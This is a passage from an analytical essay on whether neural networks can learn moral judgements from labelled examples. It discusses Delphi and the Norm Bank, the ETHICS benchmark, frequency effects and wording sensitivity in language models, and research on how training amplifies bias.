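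Delphi began as T5, a pretrained Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Further training on common-sense questions turned T5 into a model called Unicorn, which Delphi's builders then fine-tuned on 1,388,260 Norm Bank examples. The fine-tuning took about 72 hours. Skipping the common-sense training lowered accuracy only from 93.5% to 93.3% on free-form questions, where Delphi has to judge a described action.

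The results below compare Delphi with OpenAI models that had no moral fine-tuning of this kind. In some GPT-3 runs, Delphi's builders put a few worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows results on a separate test of 259 situations that they wrote themselves.

| Model | Norm Bank | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-3, 30 examples in the prompt | 82.8% | 72.6% |
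| GPT-3, 3 examples in the prompt | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% | |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% | |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% | |

Delphi's 92.8% is the average of two scores, 91.2% for free-form questions and 94.3% for statements that it had to accept or reject. Three crowdworkers voted on whether each of Delphi's worded answers was plausible, which is an easier standard to meet than matching the original label. When Delphi had to sort actions into good, neutral and bad, its accuracy was 80.4%. Merging "good" with "neutral" raised it to 93.5%, but always giving the most common answer would score 66.1% on that two-way version.

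Jiang and colleagues conclude from the gap between Delphi and GPT-4 that general training and alignment don't fully equip a language model to predict moral judgements. That was a reasonable conclusion about models from 2023 and earlier, but much stronger models have come out since, so 79.5% is not an estimate of a current system's score. Some of Delphi's lead probably also comes from having been trained on the Norm Bank's labelling conventions, such as marking "eating apples" neutral when another annotator might call it good. GPT-3 could not learn those conventions without examples.

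### What did more examples buy?

The builders also trained a smaller T5 model on different shares of the Norm Bank. It reached 86.9% with 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,400, and 93.2% with all of them. A companion experiment on the same small model gives a result for an intermediate amount of data, and another relevant to the data-requirement argument.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Error |
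|---|---|---|
| About 1,400, mixed | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| About 13,900, mixed | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| About 97,000, simple situations only | 87.1% | 12.9% |
| 1.39 million, mixed | 93.2% | 6.8% |

The first tenfold increase in data raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The next hundredfold increase raised it by 3.5 points, or about 1.75 for each factor of ten. Each tenfold increase removed about a fifth of the remaining errors.

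The third row covers situations with no added context, such as "ignoring" rather than "ignoring a phone call from my friend during working hours". A model trained on about 97,000 of these did no better than one trained on 1,400 mixed examples. Variety, which the second premise treats as an obstacle, seems to have helped here, since the model learned more per example from the varied set. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a data set.

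Increasing the number of examples in GPT-3's prompt from 3 to 30 raised its accuracy on the Norm Bank by 7.6 points, but lowered it by 2.8 points on the 259 new situations, which came from a different source than the examples. With only 259 cases, that drop could easily be chance, but there was no visible improvement either.

### New situations, biases and inconsistencies

The builders created the 259 new situations by starting from a simple action and changing its context step by step. Delphi and GPT-3 both rated mowing the lawn at night negatively, but only Delphi's answer changed when the person lived in the middle of nowhere. Adding context always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases by a similar amount. Delphi's accuracy on these situations was 88.7%, about 4 points below its Norm Bank score. The margin of error for a sample this size is also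 about 4 points, so the drop could be real or close to zero.

Other tests found failures that these averages hide. Delphi rated practising the drums as acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15, but as rude at 12:30. It classed torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay. It rated genocide as wrong, but as acceptable "if it creates jobs". Delphi's developers think innocent phrases that usually accompany good actions can flip a judgement. On the public website, spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Visitors also soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from the site, which had a disclaimer within days of its launch in October 2021.

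To measure bias, Delphi's builders combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement from Delphi as a bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with 6.1% of those about socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people. It made no errors for gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world is. Delphi also judged it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean.

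Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi that adds explicit rules. It checks Delphi's judgements of an action and its parts against ten moral principles, such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on a set of morally charged trick questions but 2% worse on the Norm Bank.

### The ETHICS benchmark

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five sections on justice, deontology (duties), virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out divisive questions such as capital punishment. In the first three sections, a model scores only if it gets a whole group of four or five closely related examples right. Random guessing would get all four yes-or-no examples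 in a group right about 6% of the time. A harder test set contains examples that earlier models tended to get wrong.

At publication, ALBERT, a language model much smaller than T5, had the best average. It had been fine-tuned on about 14,000 to 28,000 examples per section. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* later reported scores for Delphi and for plain T5 after fine-tuning on only 100 examples from each section. Each cell below gives accuracy on the regular test, then on the hard one.

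| Section | ALBERT, full training set | T5, 100 examples | Delphi, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 59.9% / 38.2% | 33.9% / 21.1% | 55.6% / 43.3% |
| Deontology | 64.1% / 37.2% | 16.9% / 11.0% | 49.6% / 31.0% |
| Virtue | 64.1% / 37.8% | 1.6% / 0.8% | 29.5% / 18.2% |
| Utilitarianism | 81.9% / 67.4% | 82.8% / 70.4% | 84.9% / 76.0% |
| Commonsense | 85.1% / 59.0% | 69.9% / 55.4% | 81.0% / 69.0% |

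The comparison between T5 and Delphi is fairly well controlled, since both models are the same size and were given the same 100 examples. Delphi's earlier moral training helped in every section, most in the three with grouped scoring. The commonsense result is less well controlled, because Delphi had already been trained on short scenarios from that section.

ALBERT's scores don't belong on the same learning curve because it is a different and smaller model, but they show that the number of labels alone can be a poor guide to performance. Plain T5 trained on 100 utilitarian examples slightly outscored ALBERT trained on nearly 14,000. In the virtue section, where models judge whether a character trait fits a described person, 100 examples were far too few even for Delphi.

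### What this means for the second premise

If the second premise means that a network needs an unobtainable number of labels to predict most everyday moral judgements, these results count strongly against it. A pretrained model got about 87% of Norm Bank cases right after training on 1,400 examples, which a modest group of crowdworkers could label in an afternoon. Pretraining on ordinary text clearly contributed to this accuracy, so a network without pretraining wouldn't match it with the same number of examples.

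The premise seems much more plausible if the aim is a very low error rate. The small T5 model's error fell from 13.1% to 6.8% as its data grew a thousandfold. This fits an error proportional to *n*^−0.095, where *n* is the number of examples, because ln(13.1/6.8)/ln(1,000) is about 0.095. If the pattern continued, reducing the error to 1% would take nearly nine more tenfold increases, or roughly 800 trillion examples. This isn't a reliable forecast, because it extends three data points across nine orders of magnitude, and the curve would probably flatten long before that, at the level where people disagree about the labels. A larger model would also start from a lower error. But the calculation shows that collecting more of the same data is an impractical way to get from a good score to a nearly perfect one.

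A more basic problem is that these learning curves don't test distributional shift. The Norm Bank's test questions come from the same sources as its training questions, and the same programs turned both into examples. The Moral Machine network was trained and tested on the same twenty kinds of character. Such curves can show how quickly a network learns the judgements in one collection, but the second premise is about the variety of moral situations in general, including ones nobody thought to collect.

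Delphi+, an improved version of Delphi, shows how much a test on Norm Bank questions can miss. Its builders picked out 78,131 questions that visitors had put to the public website, many about race, gender and other social identities, and paid people to correct the answers. After the model was trained on these as well, its error rate on the human-rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 6.1% to 2.0% for socioeconomic groups. But its accuracy on free-form Norm Bank questions barely changed, going from 93.5% to 93.4%.

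## Do networks trained on moral judgements learn only frequencies?

The first premise of the data-requirement argument is that networks learn the statistical frequencies of their examples, not the reasons behind them. High scores like Delphi's don't refute this premise, because a network can score well by relying on cues, such as a walking stick on a bus, that usually accompany the morally relevant facts. Although we can work out mathematically what training rewards, we need experiments to find out what a trained network computes.

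### What training rewards

Designers who train a network on moral judgements usually minimise the average, over all labelled examples, of

−log *p*(judgement | situation).

Here *p*(judgement | situation) is the probability that the network gives to the judgement a person actually made, as in the earlier bus example. Let *q* be the share of people who answer "wrong" and *p* the network's output. The average loss is then

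[−*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)] + [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))].

The first bracket measures how much people disagree, and training can't reduce it. The second bracket, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. With *q* = 0.8, the first bracket is 0.500. A network that outputs 0.95 has a total loss of 0.640, even though it sides with the majority, so training pushes its output back towards 0.8. The loss is lowest when the network accurately predicts the share of people who make each judgement, even if most of them are wrong.

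According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the builders of Delphi+ asked at least three people about each question taken from the public website, and kept conflicting answers in the training data to accommodate different views.

So the premise is correct about the target of training. But a network can reach that target using different features, and its answers about new rides depend on which ones it uses.

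Suppose half the standing passengers on a bus need a seat. If a man stays seated when a standing passenger needs his seat, 80% of people condemn him, compared with 10% when the passenger doesn't need it. All but a few of the passengers who need a seat carry a stick, and only a few of the others do. The table compares the lowest loss a network can reach using need with the lowest it can reach using only the stick.

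| Passengers with a misleading stick or lack of one | Loss using need | Loss using the stick |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.413 | 0.471 |
| 1% | 0.413 | 0.425 |
| None | 0.413 | 0.413 |

Training favours the network that uses need over the one that uses the stick only because the data include exceptions, cases where need and the stick don't go together. Without exceptions, both networks match the frequencies equally well, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one the designers get. For a woman without a stick who is about to faint, the network that uses need outputs 0.8, while the one that uses the stick outputs 0.135 in the 5% case.

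A network can therefore match frequencies and respond to reasons at the same time. In this example, the network that responds to need matches the frequencies better. It may still lack any understanding of *why* need matters, but to predict failure on new cases, the premise need only be that networks respond to the wrong features.

### Can a model do more than mimic a poll?

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) criticised Delphi soon after its release. The training details were not yet public, so they assumed that its builders had used the objective above. They argue that even if the model achieves a low loss and generalises well to held-out examples, we can expect it only to mimic the population, giving roughly the spread of answers that a poll of the same people would give. They don't think we can expect it to learn an "inherent and generalizable sense of ethics".

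Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a competition to judge an ox's weight was very close to the truth. Averaging works here because the ox's weight is a single fact that anyone can check. Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality the same way, and point out that a majority in parts of Europe holds anti-Roma views. In their view, a society forms its ethics through debate and dissent, and a model trained on opinions from one moment does not take part in that process.

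A revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* replies to these criticisms. It accepts that Delphi "gathers the statistically dominant answers", and compares this to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. Treating the dominant opinion as correct would require further arguments, which Delphi's builders say they don't offer. They also reject the charge that conflicting judgements make a poor starting point for ethics, because moral philosophers routinely begin with contradictory intuitions and revise them until they fit together. They admit, however, that Delphi doesn't resolve contradictions this way.

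The survey comparison is only partly convincing. The World Values Survey reports the percentage of people who hold a view, whereas Delphi outputs "it's rude" with no estimate of how many people would agree. Talat and colleagues had already argued that giving a moral judgement is prescriptive, whatever the builders intend.

The two sides mostly agree on the first premise, though, since both describe Delphi as a forecast of opinion. Mimicking a population is harder than it sounds, because a survey covers only the questions on its form, and a network can only forecast a new poll by using features that would affect people's answers. If its forecasts were right in all kinds of unfamiliar situations, it would be responding to much the same considerations as people. The majority could still be wrong, but that is a different objection.

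Another point from Talat and colleagues supports the premise more directly. Delphi answered "it's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first is imprudent and the second breaks a religious rule, but neither is obviously immoral. A network trained on short verdicts can match how often people call something bad without distinguishing these kinds of badness. The labels don't contain the distinction, so the network would have to learn it from other text.

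### Common answers and rare situations

The best evidence that frequency affects language models' output comes from tasks unrelated to morality. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, many of which have exactly one correct answer, so it shouldn't matter how common that answer is. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when the answer was an unlikely sequence of words.

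The frequency of the task mattered too. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result for counting letters. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

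Bayes' rule helps explain this. A good next-word predictor combines the evidence in the prompt with how common each continuation is. Suppose the details of a case favour "wrong" over "fine" by three to one, but people say "fine" nine times as often as "wrong" about actions of this kind. The combined odds are three to nine, so the probability of "wrong" is 25%. Predicting "fine" is sensible on average, but it will tend to fail in the unusual cases where the common verdict doesn't apply.

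Some of Delphi's mistakes look like the result of learning only frequencies. It correctly judged that killing a bear is wrong and gave the same answer for a cute bear, but it changed its verdict for an ugly one. Perhaps the words that appear near "ugly" in its training data caused the change, though nobody has traced this error.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how the frequency of a concept in training data affects models that connect images with text. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five pretraining collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. To check whether models did better on common concepts only because the training data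 contained more near-copies of the test images, they removed the 50 million most similar images from a collection of 200 million, and the pattern remained.

Udandarao and colleagues also found that a large fraction of the concepts were rare. The same is probably true of kinds of moral situation, though nobody has measured it. Suppose there are a million kinds, and the *r*th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*r*, a pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. The 100,000 most common kinds then make up 84% of all cases. The other 900,000 make up 16%, and a training set the size of Delphi's, with 1.39 million examples, would contain on average less than one example of each.

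In this model, about one case in six is of a kind the network has probably never seen. A network that falls back on the common answer will be least accurate on these cases. Berberich and Diepold also expect the extreme situations that matter most for safety to be in the tail of rare cases.

The image results may not apply directly to these cases, because Udandarao and colleagues studied rare concepts, whereas a rare moral situation often consists of common ones. Few people have written about a passenger fainting next to a sleeping nurse on a bus, but many have written about fainting, nurses and buses. Whether a network handles the situation depends on how well it combines familiar concepts.

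### When the wording changes

A network that responds to the morally relevant facts should give the same answer when a question is reworded without changing those facts. Oh and Demberg (2025) tested this with Moral Machine dilemmas in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They followed up a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, who had reported that several language models shared human preferences such as saving people over pets.

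Oh and Demberg first found a flaw in how Takemoto had generated the dilemmas. Choosing "Case 1" counted as a preference for saving more people about three times out of four, and as a preference for saving pets over humans about as often. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to have moral views. Oh and Demberg balanced the two options and asked four openly available models about each dilemma in 16 wordings. The changes included swapping the order of the options, replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and changing the punctuation between sections.

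They also wrote clear cases, in which one option kills people and the other spares them. The accuracy figures below are averages over the different wordings.

| Model | Same choice in all 16 wordings of a dilemma | Accuracy in clear cases, "Case 1/2" | Accuracy in clear cases, "(A)/(B)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 89.5% | 51.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01% | 88.4% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.3% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
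| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the largest model understands the task but can't reason reliably about conflicting values. The 12.6% figure understates the model's consistency, because one changed answer in 16 counts as a failure. On average, a new wording changed 16% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers with "Case" labels and 25% with letter labels. Some changes may also be due to chance, because the models chose their words partly at random.

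Close dilemmas make the results even harder to interpret. If people are almost evenly split, a network that predicts their judgements perfectly will give the two options nearly equal probabilities, so a trivial change can reverse its choice. The network might therefore look inconsistent even if it is using all the right features.

This can't excuse every failure. In dilemmas between people and pets, where most people prefer to save the humans, Oh and Demberg compared each model's choices across three wordings at a time. Random guessing would give differing choices 75% of the time. Llama 3 8B's choices differed 56% of the time and Mistral 7B's about 36%. Both models were more consistent than random guessing, but their choices still depended heavily on wording. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and much stronger ones now exist, so these percentages don't describe current systems.

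### Evidence that networks learn more than frequencies

McCoy and colleagues' own results are hard to explain by frequency alone. When GPT-4 had to reverse a sequence of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was unlikely. Long, improbable sequences would hardly ever have appeared in its training text, so a system that only repeated common answers should have almost always failed on them. GPT-4 seems to have learned something like the procedure for reversing words, which it applied less reliably when the answer was an unlikely sequence.

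Delphi similarly handled many combinations that its builders had made up. It judged killing a bear to save a child acceptable, but killing a bear to please a child wrong. It called throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. A tally of good and bad words would be unlikely to produce the last judgement, since neither "throwing" nor "meatball" is rude by itself.

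The bear examples are weaker evidence because a network could get them right by giving "save a child" a large positive weight, "please a child" a small positive weight, and "killing a bear" a negative weight of intermediate size. Better tests use a phrase whose effect depends on the action. For example, "with your eyes closed" makes no moral difference to riding a bus as a passenger, but it makes driving one wrong.

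One experiment in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* tests how well Delphi performs when the cases change. Delphi's builders used DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless posts that people wrote in four increasingly difficult rounds. For the second round, people edited posts from the first, and for the third they adapted real hateful content from the internet. The builders fine-tuned Delphi and T5, the language model it is built on, on 100 posts from the first round only. They scored both models with F1, which penalises missed hate speech and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

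| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 86.3 | 71.1 | 66.3 | 65.1 |
| T5 | 86.7 | 62.0 | 49.9 | 55.3 |

The two models performed equally well on posts like those they had just trained on, but Delphi did much better in the later rounds. Its moral training apparently helped it generalise to different posts. However, Delphi's training data included 22,426 examples based on potentially offensive online posts, so part of its advantage may come from training on similar material. Its score also fell by 20 points between the first round and the third, which suggests that it relied partly on cues specific to the first.

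Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car, systematically varying the number of people in each group and their age, gender, fitness and social status. They gave the dilemmas to more than 50 language models and had another model sort the models' stated reasons into 16 types. Some types were consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as saving the most lives, and others were deontological, appealing to duties or principles such as protecting the vulnerable.

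Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were the same size. The models should respond to this difference, but the test is fairly easy to pass. "Save the most lives" doesn't help choose between one girl and one elderly woman, so even a model imitating typical human explanations would mention it less often in that case.

The models' reasons also depended on whether they gave them before or after deciding. Reasons given before were mostly deontological, while those given afterwards were more often consequentialist. At least some of these explanations probably don't describe what produced the choice. Samway and colleagues warn that a model can reach a suitable decision through flawed reasoning and then fail in a new situation, which is the main worry behind the first premise.

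Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on its explanations. A language model represents a phrase as a long list of numbers, which gives the phrase a position in a space. Oh and Demberg cite a 2022 study by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, who found that phrases' positions along one direction in this space matched people's ratings of how acceptable they were. This shows that the numbers contain information about moral judgements. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, or that the direction tracks need rather than sticks. To find out, researchers would have to move a phrase along that direction and see whether the model's verdict changes as it should.

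The claim that networks learn *only* frequencies therefore looks false if taken literally. There is good support for the weaker claim that networks use a mixture of relevant features and misleading cues, and rely on the cues most where examples are rare. This affects what kind of data they need. Another million ordinary bus rides would do little to teach a network that a woman who is about to faint needs a seat. A much smaller number of rides could help a lot if some passengers needed a seat but had no walking stick, and others had a stick but didn't need a seat.

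### The shared-life objection

A philosophical version of the premise is that no set of examples could be enough by itself, because people rely on a shared human life to extend examples to new cases. The idea owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to add 2 repeatedly. After 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. The finite list of examples he has seen doesn't rule this out. Other people write 1,002 because their training and natural reactions are similar.

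On this view, moral examples work in the same way. Someone who knows what exhaustion or pain feels like will easily go from "offer your seat to an elderly woman" to "offer it to a man who has just had surgery". A machine has never been tired, so it has no more basis for this step than for going from elderly women to people in grey coats.

The logical point is sound, and the no-free-lunch theorem supports it. The objection adds a claim about where the right inductive bias comes from. But a network might acquire a similar bias from text, since people have written at length about being tired and in pain. Delphi, for example, judged that hitting someone with a meatball is rude and hitting them with a metal ball is dangerous, though it has no experience of being hit by either.

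If the objection is about behaviour, it predicts that networks will agree with people on situations close to their training examples but, on unfamiliar ones, make mistakes that hardly any human would make. More examples of the familiar kind shouldn't help much. Delphi's answer about the ugly bear fits this prediction, while its answer about the meatball counts against it. A fairer test would put the same new situations to the network, to people from the population that supplied the labels, and to people from a distant culture. If the network's disagreements with the labelling population were no larger or stranger than the distant culture's, the lack of a shared life would make little practical difference.

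Bodily experience may also affect the labels themselves. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kathryn Francis and colleagues, in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than when reading them as text. So a network that perfectly learned people's judgements about written descriptions could still mispredict what they would do on a real bus. Researchers could measure this gap, and perhaps reduce it by collecting judgements in more realistic settings.

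Some defenders of the objection would say that even a network that agreed with people in every case would only be imitating them. Talat and colleagues come close to this when they argue that models lack the agency to take part in moral debate or to be accountable for a verdict. That may be a good reason not to give a machine moral authority, but a model could lack agency and still answer every case correctly, so the argument doesn't show that a network trained on moral examples would be unreliable.

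## Why do trained models exaggerate the bias in their data?

The third premise of the data-requirement argument is that moral examples carry human bias and that training amplifies it. The reason for the amplification isn't obvious. The earlier calculations showed that the loss function pulls a network's output towards the share of people who gave each answer, and a network that matched those shares exactly would copy the bias in its examples without adding to it.

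### From a probability to a verdict

Part of the exaggeration can arise when a program turns the network's probabilities into verdicts. Suppose raters call an act wrong in 70% of cases, and nothing in the descriptions distinguishes those cases from the rest. The network's best estimate is then a 0.7 probability of "wrong" for every case. A program that always picks the most likely label will output "wrong" 100% of the time. A program that samples, choosing "wrong" with probability 0.7, will output it about 70% of the time, as the raters did.

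Picking the most likely label amplifies the bias in the data, but designers usually do it because it is more accurate than sampling. It matches the rater's label in 70% of cases, while sampling matches it in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

The exaggeration is larger when the descriptions leave more cases undecided. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the descriptions settle 60, with 42 labelled "wrong" and 18 "not wrong", and each of the other 40 has a 70% chance of being labelled "wrong". A model that picks the most likely label will call all 40 of those "wrong", giving 82 "wrong" verdicts in total, compared with 70 in the data. If the descriptions settled all 100 cases, there would be no exaggeration.

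The same step can widen a gap between groups. In the earlier bus example, raters condemned 60% of the young men who stayed seated and 40% of the young women. If nothing else distinguishes the rides, a program that picks the likeliest label condemns all of the men and none of the women, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) observed this effect with real human judgements. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers gave that answer for 65% of new arrays. Glickman and Sharot then retrained the network on other sets of labels, most with the same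 small bias towards "more sad".

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The random labels work like the 70/30 example. The faces gave no information about an array's label, so the network answered "more sad" every time. When the labels were nearly all correct, the same 3-point bias didn't grow. This suggests that amplification is a greater danger for moral questions people disagree about than for those they mostly agree on.

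A network doesn't always behave this way, even if it picks the most likely label. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports training a network on 50,000 small pictures labelled "animal" or "object", with 30% of the cats deliberately mislabelled as objects. Training continued until the network fitted every label, including the false ones. On new pictures, it called roughly 30% of cats objects and made few mistakes about other animals. It behaved like a sampler, presumably because it had memorised individual cats. A program that gave each new cat the label of the most similar cat in the training set would do much the same.

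In this experiment, always picking the likeliest label would have improved the results, because the minority labels were mistakes. When 30% of raters disagree with the majority about a moral question, they may be careless or have a good reason, and picking the likeliest label discards their answer either way.

### How researchers measure amplification

The best-known evidence comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They studied models that label pictures with an activity or an object and with the sex of the person shown. Their bias score for an activity *o* and a group *g* is

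*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ *c*(*o*, *g*′),

where *c* counts the pictures with both labels and the sum covers all groups. In the training pictures of cooking, the cook was a man 33% of the time. The trained model put a man in that role only 16% of the time, so the score for women rose from about 0.67 to 0.84.

Zhao and colleagues defined mean amplification as the average rise in the score for whichever group made up more than half of an activity's pictures. It was 0.050 across 212 activities and 0.036 across 66 kinds of object in a second collection. Activities already heavily skewed, with a score above 0.7 for one sex, had a larger average rise of 0.072. But only 46% of activities and 66% of objects showed any amplification.

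Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure, including that it ignores how common each group is. In the object collection, about 71% of all the people were men, but only 56% of those pictured with ovens were, so ovens were associated with women. The measure treated ovens as associated with men because most of the people pictured with them were men. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure therefore recorded a reduction in bias.

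The measure also combines two kinds of error. The share of men among people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model could have predicted keyboards too often in pictures of men, or labeled people as men too often in pictures with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it did the second, and that it predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men.

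Their directional measure separates the two. To find out how much group membership affects the verdict, let Δ be the share of a group that gets a label from the model minus the share that has the label in the data. Let *y* be 1 if the group and the label go together in the data more often than chance would predict, and 0 otherwise. Amplification is the average, over all groups and labels, of

*y*Δ − (1 − *y*)Δ.

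For the bus rides, suppose the model condemns 75% of the men and 25% of the women, compared with 60% and 40% in the data. Each difference widens the gap by 15 points, so amplification is 0.15. If the model condemned all the men and none of the women, amplification would be 0.40. A score of zero means the model is exactly as biased as its data, and a negative score means it is less biased.

A machine that judges people's conduct must not let their group influence the verdict. The object pictures provide little evidence of amplification in the corresponding direction, from a person's sex to the object. Wang and Russakovsky trained a new network on them and measured amplification of 0.0009, with a margin of error of 0.0017. In the other direction, from object to sex, it was 0.0267. Covering the people in the pictures raised the older measure from 0.010 to 0.019, though the network had less information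 about sex that could bias it.

The cut-off for turning a probability into a label can also strongly affect the measured amplification. Zhao and colleagues' model labelled 75.6% of the people in the object pictures as men, when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the two percentages matched, and amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. In this case, nearly all of the measured amplification came from turning probabilities into labels.

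### A controlled experiment with inverted pictures

In ordinary picture collections, researchers can't vary the bias while keeping everything else the same. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this problem by creating artificial groups. They took standard collections of small pictures, randomly labelled half of the classes "positive" and the other half "negative", and trained networks to tell them apart. They inverted the colours of some pictures to create two groups, inverted and normal. They repeated the procedure with 20 random assignments of classes and averaged the results, so that the findings wouldn't depend on a single split.

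A number ε between 0 and 0.5 controlled the bias. Each positive picture had a probability of 0.5 − ε of being inverted, and each negative picture had a probability of 0.5 + ε. With ε = 0.3, for example, 20% of positive pictures and 80% of negative ones were inverted. A network could get 80% of answers right by checking only whether a picture was inverted. It would classify every inverted picture as negative, although only 80% of them were, and so amplify the bias by 0.20 on the directional measure.

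On pictures of clothing, the networks did not amplify the bias at ε = 0, where there was none, or at ε = 0.5, where it was already complete. They consistently amplified it in between, generally more as the bias grew, until it was close to the maximum. The pattern was similar on harder pictures of animals and everyday objects, but amplification peaked at a lower level of bias.

Hall and colleagues then varied the networks' capacity, meaning how complicated a rule they could learn. They changed the number of layers (from 8 to 110), the width of the layers, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each time, amplification was lowest at a medium capacity and rose as capacity decreased or increased from there. They suggest that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large networks can detect both inversion and content, and use inversion to increase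 the confidence of their predictions.

The link between amplification and overconfidence was weaker. A network is overconfident if, for instance, it is right less than 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. Amplification rose with overconfidence among high-capacity networks but fell as overconfidence rose among low-capacity ones, so overconfidence isn't a reliable sign of amplified bias.

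Hall and colleagues tested how training-set size affects amplification, which bears directly on the second premise. They trained networks on between a tenth and all of a 50,000-picture training set, making more passes over the smaller sets so that every network had the same number of updates. Accuracy always improved with more pictures, but amplification was greatest at an intermediate size. The researchers think that networks trained on very few pictures memorise accidental patterns and never learn the bias well enough to exaggerate it.

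So a shortage of labelled examples can make bias worse, and collecting more can help. But designers who start with a very small set may see amplification rise before it falls. Keeping the set small doesn't solve the problem, because the networks trained on very small sets were also the least accurate.

Amplification also varied greatly during training. At ε = 0.3 it was strongest early on, when the networks had learned to recognise inversion but not much else. It then declined as they learned the content, with a slight rise near the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making inversion the answer and content the group, the networks at first reduced the bias. In another experiment, they blended two pictures, one showing the group and the other the class, and varied how visible each was. Networks reduced the bias when the group was harder to see than the class, and amplified it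 when the group was clearly easier to see.

Written moral cases may often encourage amplification. A network can easily detect the word "man" or "woman" in a description of a bus ride, but working out whether someone ought to have given up a seat is much harder. Nobody has run this experiment on moral descriptions, though, and Hall and colleagues caution that their results cover only image tasks with two classes and two groups.

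### Why gradient descent learns the majority first

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, offer a mathematical account of the early phase for data in which one group is much smaller than the other. They split the loss into a part from the majority and a part from the minority:

*L* = *L*₁ + *L*₀.

If the minority supplies 3% of the examples, *L*₀ has little effect on the direction in which training shifts the weights. The network therefore moves towards the predictor it would have reached from majority examples alone, which Bachoc and colleagues call a stereotypical predictor. Under their assumptions, a predictor that fits both groups lies close by. But near the stereotypical predictor, the majority's examples no longer shift the weights and the minority's shift them very little, so training almost stalls.

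In a test on a picture collection with a minority of about 3%, the weights had to move only 0.6% of their overall size from the stereotypical predictor, but this took 469 passes through the data on average. Designers often stop training after a few hundred passes. A network trained on moral cases of which 3% come from a minority culture might have the same problem, which would barely affect its average accuracy.

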